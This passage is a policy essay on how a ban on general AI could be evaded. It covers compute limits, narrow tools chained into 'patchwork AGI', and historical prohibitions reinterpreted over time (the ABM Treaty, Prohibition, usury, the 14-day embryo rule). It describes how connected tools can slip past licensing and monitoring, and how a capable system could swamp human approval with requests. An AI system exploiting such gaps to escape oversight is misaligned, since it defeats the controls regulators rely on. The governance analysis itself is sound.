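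A schedule works best alongside research restrictions, because slower progress means smaller cuts and smaller mistakes. If restrictions held the yearly gain to 1.3 and the limit fell at the same rate, it would stay above 10^22 FLOP for more than 17 years. Without restrictions, it would stay above that level for only about four years, even on the old threefold estimate. But 17 years is short for a ban meant to last decades, and chips would probably improve in the meantime. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the growth in computation per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. At that rate, the computing power of sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would cost about $6,000 after 17 years, and inspectors would have to look for it in small offices and homes.

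## How permitted narrow tools can add up to a general system

The compute limits discussed so far mostly apply to one model at a time. But people who buy AI tools often connect them, and the connected tools can do things that none of them can do alone. Most proposals would permit tools because they are narrow, so a ban's effect depends heavily on how it defines "narrow."

### Four meanings of "narrow"

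A system is narrow in training if its developers taught it a single task, and narrow in ability if it can't do much else. It is narrow in purpose if its maker sells it for one job. It is narrow in permitted actions if it can affect only a few things in the world, however much it knows.

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is narrow in every sense. Many newer products pass one test and fail another:

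| System | Training | Ability | Purpose | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| General chatbot that can only display text | Broad | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
| The same model, sold as a tax adviser | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| The tax adviser, with access to a client's email and bank account | Broad | Broad | Narrow | Broad |

Some people call a language model narrow because developers first train it to do one thing, predict the next piece of text. But Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that predicting text well takes so many different skills that the training produces a general system.

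A licensing office can most easily check a tool's purpose, because the applicant writes it on the form, but officials can learn little from it about what the tool can do. Requiring tools to have only narrow abilities would make many of them worse. Driving is nominally a narrow task, but Aguirre points out that a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to do it reliably. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) similarly uses translation as an example of a safe service that benefits from very broad knowledge.

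A compute limit might even encourage developers to sell broadly capable systems as narrow tools. Aguirre expects a developer with a fixed amount of compute to use perhaps half of it to build a general model and the rest to make that model excellent in a few fields. The result could be a system licensed only for contract work that is superhuman at contract law and near-human at most other things.

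### A computer-use model that could drive robots

OpenAI promoted its Astra model for coding and operating computers. The week after the release, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the results as "astonishingly good" by the fifth version.

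Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a more systematic test that followed in November. The testing firm gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, carrying a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher. A model got five practice attempts at each task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Full success scored 100, and partial progress earned partial credit.

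| Model | Successful attempts out of 100 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at the piano and abacus tasks and at fitting a part onto a moving cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But together the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

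Results on real hardware are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra operate a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for the original Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in all 143 earlier valid attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in a ranking that covers many robot tests, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots.

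So a licence for "computer use", granted on the day of Astra's release, would have covered a passable robot operator within about a week, without any change to the model. The tests show that a product's purpose is a poor guide to its ability. But the models tested were general-purpose to begin with, so the tests don't show that narrow ability tends to spread, and there is no reason to expect AlphaFold to operate a robot. A licensing office would still have a problem, because specialising a general model is often the cheapest way to make a tool, and most applications would therefore probably be for systems more like Astra than like AlphaFold.

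### Aguirre's three-part test

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, doesn't rely on narrowness alone. He thinks the most acute risks arise when a system combines three properties, which he defines roughly as follows:

- Strong autonomy means that a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or that someone could easily make it do so.
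- Strong generality means that it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new ones.
- Strong intelligence means that it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, AlphaFold only in intelligence and a self-driving car only in autonomy. Under Aguirre's proposal, a developer could train a system with one strong property without asking permission. A system with two would require registration before training, and a safety case and independent audits before release. For a system with all three, a government would have to approve a safety plan before training began. The developer would also face strict liability, so it would have to pay for any harm the system did even if nobody could prove negligence. Makers of weak, narrow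 or passive systems could claim a "safe harbour" and face only ordinary liability.

This scheme mostly restricts general AI rather than banning it. It bans only systems that exceed 10^27 FLOP in training, a thousand times MIRI's limit, or 10^20 FLOP per second in operation.

The test permits highly capable or highly general tools as long as they are limited in some other way, but the three properties (capability, generality and autonomy) are hard to keep apart. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing any one of them tends to increase the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. He also approves of combining tools into a system that is highly general and highly capable as a whole, provided that people strictly control it and no component comes close to general AI. Only its lack of autonomy keeps such a system out of the most dangerous category, and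 autonomy is probably the easiest of the three properties for a customer to add.

### Why customers remove the person

In the older essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern distinguishes a tool, which only gives people information, from an agent, which acts on its own. Gwern argues that customers will want to add the ability to act to tools.

Part of the argument is that as tools get faster, human supervision accounts for more of the delay. Suppose a tool takes 90 minutes to draft a report and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Dropping the check saves a tenth of the time. If a better tool can write the draft in one minute, dropping the check makes the whole process 11 times as fast.

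People may also stop adding much to the tools they use. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes just a misplaced click.

Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study, when to look something up and how long to think. In principle, an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can always just answer the question, but this assumes it has had enough experience to learn when acting helps. Language models weaken this part of the argument, because they learned most of what they know by predicting fixed text, without acting on anything.

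But a tool that didn't need to act to learn can still act later. Holden Karnofsky, an early defender of tool AI whom Gwern quotes at length, wrote that tools and agents both calculate the best action, but a tool displays it while an agent carries it out. He found this reassuring because programmers can choose to have the program display the result, but a regulator might be less reassured, since customers can still choose to carry out the action.

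The economic argument assumes that users compete and that mistakes don't harm them too much. Gwern concedes that regulation or fear of disaster may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although the pressure to adopt them will remain. Aviation is a fair counterexample, since autopilots have handled most of a typical flight for decades but large airliners still carry two pilots. But crashes are public and terrible, whereas few people would notice if an accounting firm stopped checking its AI's spreadsheets.

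### General ability without a general model

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each for a bounded task. One service might translate and another design circuits, while others would develop new services. Together they could eventually do everything a superintelligent agent could, without anyone having to build one. Drexler thinks the case for handing strategic control to machines is weak even under competition. Some tactical situations require machine speed, but people could still choose strategies at their own pace from excellent options prepared by AI.

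This picture assumes that people keep making those choices and that each service stays within its task. On the second assumption, Drexler writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents" and warns that coupled services may start to behave like an agent without anybody intending it. People could also use the services to build an agent on purpose.

Gwern and Drexler disagree about who ends up in charge, but both expect AI to become enormously capable. A world of bounded services might satisfy a ban meant to keep AI under human control. But if the ban is meant to stop AI from doing most cognitive work, it would have failed once the services covered most tasks, even if each service did only what it was told.

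*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how this might happen without a plan. It uses the term "patchwork AGI" for general ability that first appears in a network of agents, none of which is general. In its example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. The first delegates the parts, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts figures from the documents, and the fourth runs code to find trends. The first then writes up the results.

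Their argument assumes that the agents' skills complement one another, that connecting them is cheap and that specialists cost less than one top model. The last assumption is doubtful in an open market, where a single strong model can often do all four jobs. Under a ban, though, the strongest general models would be illegal. Buyers who wanted broad ability would have to assemble it from permitted parts, so the ban would make a patchwork more likely.

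It would also be hard to say when a patchwork had become general. Tomašev and colleagues think the change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduced a better program for assigning tasks. They would still count a network that included people as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it set its own objectives and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

There is some evidence that combined systems can outperform their parts. In Anthropic's robot tests, language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints themselves, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for the robot. Anthropic also reported in June 2025 that a model directing several smaller ones did about 90% better on an internal test of research tasks than the same model working alone. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat,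 so extra computation probably explains much of the gain. Neither result comes close to showing that a group of narrow systems can become general.

### Four licensed tools

Suppose a regulator licenses four tools from four companies. A planner turns a goal into a list of steps. A coding tool writes programs and runs them in a closed environment, and a search tool reads the web and summarises what it finds. A scheduler books meetings and starts computer jobs at set times. A small consulting firm buys all four and gradually connects them:

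| What the firm does | What changes | Grounds for a regulator to object |
|---|---|---|
| Uses each tool separately | Nothing | None |
| Has an employee copy the planner's steps into the other tools | The tools work on one project | None, since a person makes every transfer |
| Writes a 50-line program that passes the steps on automatically | Nobody has to read the intermediate results | Weak, because each tool still does its licensed job |
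| Lets the scheduler restart the planner every morning with the previous day's results | Work continues without anybody starting it | Good, if the ban requires supervision |
| Gives the coding tool the firm's email, budget and cloud account | The system can deal with outsiders and buy computing power | Strong, if the regulator finds out |
| Lets the coding tool write a new tool whenever the planner needs one | The system can extend its own range | Strong, but late |

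None of this requires much skill. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from MIT, observes that people can now give an AI agent access to any digital tool, and may soon be able to do the same with any robot. Each change is also small enough for officials to tolerate.

The automatic restart seems the best place to draw a line. An inspector can check the logs for a yes-or-no answer on whether a person started each round of work, whereas "general" is a matter of degree. The ban would need to specify in advance that a person must start each round, because a lenient official could otherwise count the person who set up the schedule as the supervisor.

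A stricter regulator would have objected before the firm connected anything. The office licensed the tools for their purpose, but a planner that accepts any goal and a tool that can write any program were never narrow in ability. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that planning tools can look harmless and still speed things up once capable agents arrive. The planner might even suggest the firm's later changes. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the best plan uses the owner's resources as effectively as possible, including the AI itself.

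### Licensing the whole system

An obvious reply is that regulators should assess the connected system and what it may do, rather than each product separately. Two versions of this idea are fairly concrete.

Aguirre would count all the computation behind an AI's output, including the training of every network that contributed to it. The firm's four tools would then count together, and so would a distilled model and the one it copied. This closes a gap, but his caps are high. He estimates that a model like the original GPT-4 needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person. A cap of 10^20 FLOP per second would therefore allow 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together at that speed. The count also stops wherever a human has significantly changed the input, so a firm near the cap could pay somebody to rewrite the planner's list before passing it on.

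Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on permissions. Every agent would register a role, such as "data analyst", that determines which software it could call and which data it could read. An agent that runs code could call one that handles data only through a monitored gateway. Under these rules, the consulting firm's 50-line program would fail the first time it ran. The firm would have to ask for permission, and some official would then be responsible for the combined system. They also suggest that a network may be easier to govern than one powerful model, because outsiders can watch the messages between agents but can't easily follow the reasoning inside a model.

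The official would still struggle to check every combination, because 500 licensed tools would form 124,750 possible pairs and about 2.6 billion possible groups of four. Nobody can test that many groups in advance, so an overworked office would probably approve links one pair at a time. Connecting the planner to each of the other three tools takes only three approvals, and each link looks harmless. To catch the combination, the official must ask what each tool is already connected to, and refuse if the answer is unclear.

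Regulators could also watch networks for signs of general ability. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes building such detection into the rules for AI agents, since existing schemes assume that general ability will appear in one identifiable agent. Tomašev and colleagues would track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and look for clusters that keep working closely together. This could work on a large platform that carries all the agents' messages. It wouldn't work if a firm downloaded its models and ran them on its own computers, where supposedly separate tools might be copies of one model with different instructions. Requiring human approval for important actions also has limits, because a capable system could generate more requests than people can check.

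Liability might cover some cases that inspectors miss. Aguirre wants everyone responsible for a dangerous system to share liability for the harm it does, which would give the four toolmakers a reason to block risky connections. But each of them could claim the safe harbour for narrow tools and leave the small consulting firm to pay. A drafter could deny the safe harbour to any tool that accepts instructions from another AI system. This wouldn't affect the maker of a chess program, but it would make the planner's maker think carefully about which people and systems could use the planner.

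## Older prohibitions changed by reinterpretation

Nobody knows how officials in 2045 would interpret "narrow" or "training run", but people have been reinterpreting inconvenient prohibitions for centuries, and some of these efforts are well documented. The four cases here concern missile defence, alcohol, lending at interest and research on human embryos. They are a biased sample because they are well known partly for having changed, so they can't show how often bans change this way. They are more useful for seeing how a new interpretation takes hold and who manages to stop it.

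### Missile defences in space

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Under Article V, neither could "develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. The treaty covered testing because a country with a proven system might deploy it before its rival could respond. Proposals for an AI ban restrict training for a similar reason, since a developer with a finished model can release it in minutes.

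Both sides knew that lasers or particle beams might one day replace interceptor missiles. In a side note called Agreed Statement D, they agreed to discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles" if these were "created in the future" (*Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements*, 1972, published by the Federation of American Scientists).

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on such technologies. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in a television interview that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and developing them, and restricted only deployment.

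The argument for this "broad" reading depended on Article II's definition of an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read the list as part of the definition. On that view a laser in space wasn't an ABM system, so Article V didn't cover it and only Agreed Statement D did. Sofaer also argued that Statement D would be redundant if the main text already covered future technologies. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* gave the practical case that the broad reading would make research on missile defence faster and cheaper.

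Defenders of the older, "narrow" reading pointed to the word "currently", which makes the list a set of examples. An American negotiator had proposed that word in December 1971 so that the definition would include future systems, and the Soviet delegation accepted it after an internal argument. Agreed Statement D also had a purpose under this reading. The treaty let both sides test lasers at fixed sites on land, and the statement made clear that they couldn't deploy lasers there without a further agreement.

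The day after the interview, Paul Nitze, a presidential adviser who had helped to negotiate the treaty, told McFarlane in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that the legal question was ambiguous. He added that SDI's planned five-year, $26 billion programme fitted within the narrow reading, even if Congress funded all of it. He also saw a risk in reading single sentences in isolation, because Washington's accusation that Moscow was breaking the treaty with a large radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading the treaty as a whole.

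The Soviet Union called the new, broad reading a deliberate deceit. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that it would gut the treaty, and many European members of NATO also opposed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. Within a week Reagan had partly backed down. His directive of 11 October, the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), called the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one, which left the broad reading available for later use.

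In 1987 the Defense Department tried to use the broad reading to add an interceptor to a planned space experiment that had until then involved only sensors, according to a document published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. But some 16 months after McFarlane's announcement, Sofaer described the legal work as "substantially advanced, but still incomplete" in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*. He also warned that the treaty didn't define what counted as a "component" of a new-technology system, so the broad reading might permit fewer tests than its supporters expected.

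By then the Senate had begun checking Sofaer's evidence. He had claimed that the Senate's 1972 hearings supported him. When senators showed that the hearings didn't, he blamed young lawyers on his staff and argued instead that a president could disregard much of what an earlier administration had told the Senate. Late in 1987 Congress blocked the tests that only the broad reading would have allowed. In 1988 the Senate approved another arms treaty on the condition that presidents interpret it as the president and the Senate had both understood it when the Senate gave its consent.

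In *The Treaty Power*, Joe Biden and John Ritch describe events they took part in. Biden sponsored the condition, and Ritch worked for the Senate committee. Even so, they make the useful point that under Sofaer's theory, presidents would have been bound mainly by interpretations that senators had specifically insisted on. Senators rarely insist on something that nobody disputes, so the points everyone agreed on would have been the easiest to reinterpret later. An AI treaty has the same weakness if its drafters leave out things they consider obvious, such as whether a year of weekly training sessions on one model counts as one run.

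The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in July 1993, in a letter that Malamud (1993) reported in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation*. But the treaty also limited defences against long-range missiles and permitted defences against shorter-range ones without defining the line between them. This time Washington set out to negotiate a line with the other parties, as it explained in a fact sheet that FAS republished as *The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (1994). The United States and Russia signed the resulting agreements in 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*, but they never took effect. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty in a planned, public exit under its terms.

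The broad reading looks much more like evasion than adaptation. Sofaer's original study took two and a half weeks, and he consulted none of the American negotiators except Nitze. The broad reading also contradicted thirteen years of practice by both governments, which carries a lot of weight in treaty law. Reagan had a serious argument for change, since he thought it better to defend people against missiles than to rely on threats of retaliation. But the treaty had an amendment procedure for that, and his administration preferred a reading that didn't need Soviet consent.

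A more constructive idea came from the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who early in 1987 suggested a numerical limit for each technology, such as a level of brightness for lasers, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Weaker lasers would count as research, and no one could test stronger ones in space. The treaty already had a similar threshold for radars, based on their power multiplied by their antenna area. Velikhov's proposal resembles a compute limit, and it would have raised the same question of how to update the figure as the technology improved.

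The narrow reading probably survived because many people had both a reason and the means to object. The Soviet Union stood to lose if the United States tested new defences, and the Senate controlled the money. A reinterpretation of an AI treaty might not face such opponents. If every member wanted stronger AI, no government would object as the Soviet Union did. A training run is also much harder to see from abroad than a test in space.

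### Beer that ceased to be intoxicating

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in January 1919, prohibited the manufacture and sale of "intoxicating liquors". It didn't define "intoxicating", as PorchDrinking's *Cullen-Harrison Act of 1933* (2021) notes, and brewers and winemakers thought they might escape the ban. They had some reason to think so, because a wartime law had set the limit at 2.75% alcohol, according to Milestone Documents' *Volstead Act*.

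Congress chose 0.5% instead. President Wilson vetoed the bill, partly because he thought people would give up spirits more willingly if they could still drink beer. Congress overrode him by 175 votes to 55 in the House and 65 to 20 in the Senate, according to *National Prohibition Act (1919)*. So the earliest contested interpretation made the ban stricter, arguably more so than some of its supporters had expected.

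The U.S. *National Prohibition Act* (1919) also let officials issue permits for medicinal alcohol and sacramental wine. A doctor could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days. By a widely quoted count, about 15,000 doctors and 57,000 pharmacists and drug makers applied for licences in the first months. From late 1921, a doctor could normally write no more than 100 prescriptions every 90 days. Even with that cap, 15,000 doctors could have prescribed about 760,000 gallons of spirits a year.

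During Prohibition, officials had no good way to tell patients who needed alcohol as medicine from those who just wanted to drink, and sacramental wine was no easier to police. Some people posed as rabbis to get it. Withdrawals of the wine from government-controlled warehouses rose from about 2.1 million gallons in the 1922 financial year to 2.9 million in 1924. The Federal Council of Churches, a Protestant body that supported Prohibition, concluded that genuine religious demand couldn't have grown by 800,000 gallons in two years.

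One attempt to widen the medical exemption failed. In March 1921 the outgoing attorney general, A. Mitchell Palmer, ruled that doctors could prescribe beer as well. Congress, where Prohibition's supporters still had a majority, banned medicinal beer that November. The ruling and the steady growth in sacramental wine both relied on lawful permits, but the ruling was easier to attack because a single official had published it on a particular day.

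By 1933 the majority had changed, the country was in a depression, and the government needed money. Franklin Roosevelt had won the presidency on a platform of repeal. Congress had already sent the states an amendment to end Prohibition, but they needed time to ratify it. On 13 March Roosevelt asked Congress to legalise beer of "such alcoholic content as is permissible under the Constitution" (quoted in The Mob Museum's *Happy New Beers Eve*). UPI's *Roosevelt asks Congress to allow manufacture, sale of beer* (1933) put the expected revenue at $150 million to $200 million.

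Congress couldn't authorise intoxicating drinks while the Eighteenth Amendment was in force, so it declared that beer of up to 3.2% alcohol wasn't intoxicating. The U.S. Congress' *An Act To provide revenue by the taxation of certain nonintoxicating liquor* (1933) exempted this beer from the National Prohibition Act and taxed it at $5 a barrel. Senators added wine and fruit juice of the same strength, as Harrison (1933) explained in *Modification of the National Prohibition Act*. Temperance groups objected that beer of this strength was plainly intoxicating.

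The 3.2% figure was a political choice, not a scientific finding about when drinkers got drunk, and UPI noted that the Senate had earlier considered a limit of 3.05%. The figure also made the change look smaller than it was. Congress had measured the old 0.5% limit by volume but measured the new one by weight, and 3.2% by weight is about 4% by volume. The limit had therefore risen about eightfold, though comparing the two figures directly suggests about sixfold. Anyone who monitors an AI limit should watch for similar changes in measurement, because a regulator could raise a FLOP limit without changing the number, by changing how developers count low-precision arithmetic.

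According to Annenberg Classroom's *Congress Amends Volstead Act*, Roosevelt signed the act on 22 March, nine days after his message, and beer became legal in Washington, D.C. and 20 states on 7 April. Full repeal followed in December.

For those eight months the amendment met the test for a hollow ban, since its wording was unchanged but people could lawfully buy something it was meant to stop. But calling that evasion seems unfair. Voters knew what Congress was doing and had recently elected people who promised to do it. States could still choose to stay dry, and a brewer accused of exceeding the alcohol limit had to prove that the beer was within it. If an AI ban ended like this, its supporters would have lost a public debate.

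A ban on general AI could easily copy the structure of Prohibition, which put a broad word in a text that was hard to amend and a number in an ordinary law that was easy to amend. Whoever controls the number then controls much of the ban. Beer at 0.5% was no stronger in 1933 than in 1920, so Congress had to vote to weaken the limit, but a compute limit can weaken without a vote if the same amount of compute comes to produce more capable AI.

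The 1933 act also let brewers make stronger beer on their premises if they reduced its alcohol before selling it. This was harmless because customers had no way to put the alcohol back. A similar exemption for AI would be riskier, because buyers might restore a weakened model's capabilities and the developer would still have the forbidden original.

### How lenders got round the ban on usury

The medieval Church prohibited usury. Gratian's collection of church law, compiled in about 1140, treated anything a lender demanded beyond the original sum as usury. Theologians supported the rule with passages such as Luke 6:35, "lend, hoping for nothing again". In 1179 the Third Lateran Council denied notorious usurers communion and Christian burial, and in the 1310s the Council of Vienne declared that anyone who stubbornly defended usury should be punished as a heretic.

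Trade was growing, however, and merchants needed credit. Theologians mostly kept the rule and asked what else a lender might be owed. A lender who had to borrow elsewhere because a debtor paid late had suffered a loss and could ask for compensation. Thomas Aquinas accepted that in the 13th century but rejected compensation for profit the lender might have made, on the grounds that nobody can sell what they don't yet have. Other theologians gradually accepted compensation for lost profit too, at first only in special cases where the lender had given up a real opportunity. By 1605 the Jesuit Leonard Lessius, who had studied the money market in Antwerp, was arguing that merchants there could charge simply for being without their cash.

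An exemption can turn into the normal rule. When few people had anywhere to invest, a lender who wanted to charge interest under the usury ban had to show that he had lost a chance of profit. In a busy commercial city, almost anyone could claim that. Similarly, an AI regulator might ask early applicants to prove that they need an oversized model for safety research, and later presume that every large laboratory needs one.

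Annuities avoided the word "loan". A farmer who needed 100 florins could sell an investor the right to receive 8 florins a year from his land. If the farmer later bought the right back for 100 florins, the investor had earned 8% a year and recovered his capital, just as with a loan. The law treated the contract as a sale, and Pope Martin V approved such contracts in 1425. Martin Luther attacked them a century later as usury under another name.

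The triple contract was an ingenious way around the Church's ban on usury. Suppose an investor puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business and expects a profit of about 100 florins a year. The Church allowed this because the investor shared the risk. He then gives up 30 florins of the expected profit to insure his capital, and exchanges the remaining, uncertain 70 for a fixed 50. Each contract was arguably lawful if he made it with a different person, but making all three with the same merchant amounted to lending 1,000 florins at 5%.

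The theologian Johann Eck defended the triple contract in a public debate at Bologna in 1515, with support from the Fugger banking family, which stood to benefit. Other theologians, including the Dominican Domingo de Soto, opposed it. In 1569 Pope Pius V restricted annuities to those based on productive property, and in 1586 Pope Sixtus V condemned partnerships that guaranteed the investor's capital, but neither measure had much lasting effect. Defenders of the triple contract argued that Sixtus had condemned only agreements that were already usurious, and that theirs were not.

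In 1745 a dispute over a 4% loan in Verona led Benedict XIV to issue the encyclical *Vix pervenit*. He restated the ban in full, holding that profit from the loan itself was sinful even if it was modest, the borrower was rich and the money went into a successful business. But he also accepted that a lender might be entitled to more than the principal for reasons outside the loan, and that people could invest through other kinds of contract. He warned against assuming that such a reason was always present, and declined to rule on the Verona loan. In the 1830s Rome told confessors not to trouble people who lent at the legal rate of interest.

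The case for calling this change an adaptation is quite strong. When most borrowers were peasants short of food, a ban on interest protected the poor. A merchant who borrowed to buy ships was in a different position, and his lender gave up other uses of the money. John Noonan's 1957 history, *The Scholastic Analysis of Usury*, takes the theologians' arguments seriously on these grounds. The Church also protected poor borrowers in other ways, such as by approving charitable pawnshops in 1515 that charged only enough to cover costs.

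But the triple contract is hard to defend in the same way, since its users made elaborate arrangements to reach a result that the rule forbade. It closely resembles what the consulting firm did when it connected four licensed AI tools. The comparison with AI is weaker on the harm from mistakes, because one unfair loan did limited harm, and the Church had centuries to see how credit affected people and change its position.

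### Fourteen days in a dish

In 1984 a British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that scientists stop growing human embryos in the laboratory after 14 days. An American advisory board had suggested the same limit in 1979. At about that age an embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, and can normally no longer split into twins. Warnock's committee conceded that no single stage of development was decisive, but it wanted a precise limit partly to calm public anxiety. Parliament put the limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990, and many other countries adopted it in laws or guidelines.

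For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab prevented very little, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week. Then in 2016 two teams, in Britain and the United States, reached 12 to 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Scientists soon argued for a longer limit, because many miscarriages and birth defects start in the third and fourth weeks, and researchers have very few embryos from those weeks to study.

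In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed the growth of human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research. It called for public discussion and said specialist committees could consider individual projects where national law and public opinion allowed such research. Some bioethicists objected that the society had taken away a clear limit without replacing it. The change had no direct effect in countries where the limit was set by law, but elsewhere it removed one of the main obstacles to growing embryos for longer.

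Researchers can also grow structures that resemble embryos, called embryo models, from stem cells, without using an egg or sperm. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a model with many features of a 14-day human embryo. Most lawyers think that such models fall outside the British legal definition of an embryo, and therefore outside the 14-day limit. In 2024 scientists and ethicists in Britain published a voluntary code for this research. It sets no fixed limit in days, and an oversight committee considers how long each experiment should last.

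A crude embryo model raises few ethical questions but isn't very useful. As the models improve, they become more useful, but regulators have less reason to treat them differently from embryos. An AI ban that covered only machine learning would run into the same problem, because there would be less reason to exempt other methods as they improved.

Some definitions do cover new techniques. Australia's legal definition of an embryo includes anything with a human genome whose organised development could reach the primitive streak, however it was made, and the country's licensing committee decided that one kind of stem-cell model qualified. British courts had earlier faced a similar question about cloning. The 1990 act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", but a cloned embryo never goes through fertilisation, so in 2001 a judge ruled that the act didn't cover cloning. The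 Court of Appeal disagreed, and in 2003 the House of Lords confirmed that cloned embryos were covered, because Parliament had clearly meant to regulate all live human embryos and hadn't known in 1990 that cloning would be possible. A court can therefore extend a ban to a new technology by considering the law's purpose. This would be harder for AI if a treaty's members disagreed about its purpose.

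Current proposals would extend the limit from 14 to 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended this in 2023, and Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority backed the same figure in November 2024. Supporters choose 28 days because researchers most want to study the period between the second and fourth weeks, and can study later stages with tissue from terminated pregnancies. As of 2026 these remain recommendations. The British regulator can't change the limit on its own because the limit is set by an act of Parliament.

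Supporters of a 28-day limit on embryo research can fairly call the change adaptation. They have published their reasons and asked elected politicians to decide. They could also point out that the original limit was a compromise made when nobody could test what research beyond it might achieve. Opponents reply that a limit means little if scientists move it as soon as they can reach it. They also ask what would stop a later committee from choosing 42 days for equally good reasons. Someone who believes an embryo has the full moral status of a person won't accept any of these limits, and better science can't resolve that disagreement.

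An AI compute limit would come under pressure much sooner than the embryo rule did. The embryo rule barely restricted scientists for 30 years, which gave the public time to get used to it. Many existing models already needed more compute than MIRI's proposed limit allows, so companies would want it changed from the first day. Unlike a compute limit, the embryo rule also doesn't become stricter or looser over time, because embryos develop at the same rate as they did in 1984.

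### Speed, visibility and going back

| Prohibition | Speed of the change | Visibility | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Announced in one interview and abandoned after nearly eight years | High | Complete, because nobody had tested a weapon under the new reading |
| Prohibition (beer) | Nine days from Roosevelt's message to his signature | High | Possible in law but politically hopeless |
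| Usury | About 600 years | Low outside the Church, universities and business | Two popes tried, with little success |
| 14-day rule | Five years from the 2016 experiments to the new guidelines | High for the 28-day proposals, lower for embryo models | Easy for guidelines, hard for knowledge already gained |

Slow changes to a ban may be more dangerous than fast ones. Congress redefined beer in nine days and everyone knew about it, while the usury ban changed so slowly that few people noticed within their lifetimes. Four cases are too few to prove a pattern, but on this evidence campaigners should probably worry less about a dramatic announcement, which gives opponents something to fight, than about a long series of rulings on technical questions.

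A new reading seems much harder to reverse once people rely on it. The United States could easily give up the broad reading of the ABM Treaty because SDI had stayed within the narrow one. Popes who tried to restrict annuities had to contend with merchants and landowners whose income came from annuities. Under an AI ban, officials might be able to withdraw a doubtful ruling in its first month, before anyone has trained a model under it. After two years, companies would be selling such models and hospitals would be using them.

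How openly a change is made is a better guide to whether it is evasion than how large it is. Roosevelt and the supporters of 28 days openly asked the people with authority to change the law to do so. Reagan's lawyers claimed that the ABM Treaty had always meant something different, and defenders of the triple contract made the same claim about the rule on usury. A regulator who thinks an AI limit is too strict can ask for an amendment and explain why. If the regulator instead announces that the limit never applied, the other members have good reason to ask for the original negotiating records.

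## Older prohibitions with research and security exemptions

A government with an exemption does not need to reinterpret a ban, because the text already permits what it wants to do. People then argue about whether a particular activity qualifies, and it matters a great deal who decides. Governments would probably insist on exemptions for research and defence in any AI ban. Both kinds have long appeared in treaties on whaling, Antarctic mining, biological weapons and nuclear material.

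### Whaling for scientific research

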